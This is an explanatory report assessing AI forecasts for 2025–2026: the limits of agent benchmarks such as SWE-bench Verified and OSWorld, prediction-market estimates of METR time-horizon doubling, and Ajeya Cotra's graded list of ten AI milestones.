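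Most of the qualitative predictions held up. The scenario predicted that personal-assistant agents would struggle to find users in 2025, and that coding agents would make substantial changes by themselves but often prove unreliable. Its authors graded these predictions as broadly accurate, although developers gave agents fewer instructions through Slack and Teams than the scenario implied. Grades for qualitative predictions tend to be generous because the wording can be vague. One reader pointed out that the scenario had companies updating their models "frequently" without specifying how often.

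### Whether the scores measure unassisted work

All four agent benchmarks partly meet the standard for unassisted completion, since nobody helps the agent after it starts. But people have already done much of the work by choosing a self-contained problem, gathering the files and writing a program to check the result.

RE-Bench is especially easy for agents because they can measure their progress as they work. Epoch AI notes that real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs running in parallel. The forecast of 1.1 was good, but the forecasters in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) considered RE-Bench a poor guide to whether AI research would speed up.

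OSWorld's tasks are so short that its scores are hard to apply to longer work. Multiplying the success rates of short tasks can underestimate performance on a longer one. An agent with a 72.6% chance on each two-minute task would finish five in a row about 20% of the time if the results were independent. The same calculation gives about 20% for the students, who can plainly manage ten minutes of office work. Their failures probably came from a minority of obscure tasks, and an agent's may too. Epoch AI adds that agents can do many of the tasks by typing commands instead of clicking through programs, so a high score doesn't prove that they can use software the way an office worker does.

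The doubts about SWE-bench Verified are more serious. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI declared in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The first fault raises scores and the second lowers them, so nobody can say whether the 80.9% is too high or too low, or by how much.

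Flawed tests may also explain why respondents overshot. Epoch AI doubted this explanation in January, when it estimated that 5–10% of the problems had errors. It also found that models had collectively solved 87% of the problems, so a score near the forecast of 88% wasn't impossible. OpenAI's audit makes flawed tests more plausible as a partial explanation. Respondents may have correctly judged how quickly agents were improving but overestimated how much of that improvement the benchmark could register.

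Passing the tests is also a lower standard than doing the job. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, METR found that a project's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed. Under maintainers' review, one Claude model's implied time horizon fell from about 50 minutes to about 8. If maintainers rejected the same share of passing solutions from the best agent of 2025, which scored 80.9%, it would have solved about 40% of the problems to their satisfaction.

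### The survey for 2026

AI Digest's second survey closed on 25 January 2026. Two of its questions are directly about agents, one on the best Remote Labor Index score and one on how quickly METR's time horizon is doubling. Manifold's traders expected a best Remote Labor Index score of about 30%, and Anthropic has since published a score of 41.3%.

Traders, not the survey's respondents, set the prices on Manifold's copies of the questions. In Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, 63 traders gave a median of just under four months. They gave an 18% chance to a doubling time below three months and a 5% chance to one above seven months.

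The organisers calculate the doubling time using only "frontier" models, meaning those that set a new record when they came out. They plot the logarithm of each such model's time horizon against its release date for the preceding 12 months and fit a straight line. The doubling time is ln(2) divided by the slope. If the record rises steadily from 4 hours 49 minutes to 19 hours in a year, it doubles just under twice, so the doubling time is about six months. With a doubling time of three months, it would double four times, to about 77 hours.

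With a fitted line, neither one lucky measurement in December nor the final record alone can decide the outcome. A record that stays at five hours until September and then jumps to 20 produces a different line from one that climbs steadily to 20. One trader pointed out that METR had revised its figures for late 2025 upwards. This higher starting point makes growth during 2026 look slower, even if the newest agents are as good as before.

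METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. That is close to the traders' median, though the survey's calculation could differ because it uses a fixed method and a year-end cutoff.

The survey also covers the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks into one score and isn't specific to agents. The record was 154 in January. The 24 traders in Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* gave a median of about 172, a little above Cotra's forecast of 169.

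Cotra had also predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she explains that the trend since 2019 pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised her forecast because recent progress might have been faster. By early March, she thought even 24 hours was clearly too low. METR's November figure for public models was up to 27 hours, only slightly above her forecast. But METR measured it on a new and harder set of tasks, and the old set might have given a longer horizon.

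### Ten milestones, checked in August

In January 2026, Cotra also listed ten things that AI might do by the end of the year. She gave five about an 80% chance each and the other five, which were harder, about 20% each. She checked all ten in *Hurtling through 2026*, which Planned Obsolescence published in August 2026.

| Field | Task with an 80% chance | By 13 August | Task with a 20% chance | By 13 August |
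|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Met | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not met |
| Logistics | Organise a child's party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not met |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Not met, but close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not met |
| Making games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably met | Make an excellent text adventure or visual novel | Not met |
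| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Met | Write a paper that a top journal could publish | Met in spirit |

The two logistics tasks are closest to the everyday work people hope to give agents. To organise the party, the agent has to find a date, invite the guests, track their replies, and order food within a budget while allowing for allergies. Cotra writes that all the components seem to exist, yet nobody has documented an agent doing the whole task. She thinks a full wedding is still far off because agents aren't reliable enough and lack judgment. She also reasons that people would pay for such a service, so the first wedding planned entirely by AI would make news.

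She graded the list with help from two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol. For the party, Fable's answer was that an agent had probably already organised one without anyone publishing the details, while Sol's was that it probably hadn't happened. She leaned towards Sol's answer but recorded the result as unclear. She was also unsure whether an agent could explain a proof well enough to write the mathematics paper itself. OpenAI's release of 722 AI-generated papers in October has reduced that doubt.

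Cotra concludes that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Her forecasts imply that five of the ten would be reached by the end of the year. About 60% of the period had passed by mid-August, so a steady pace would have produced three. She counted roughly four, and two of those were judgment calls. She also considered how close the other milestones were, but ten milestones are too few to distinguish a pace 40% faster than expected from luck.

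She doesn't think the result should automatically raise her estimates for more extreme events, such as the 10% chance she gave to nearly full automation of AI research by the end of 2026. She picked the ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

Her final score depends heavily on the last months of the year. Agents have completed four of the ten tasks so far, which gives her a Brier score of 0.22. If an agent also organises a party and makes the four-minute film by 31 December, and nothing else changes, her score will improve to 0.10.
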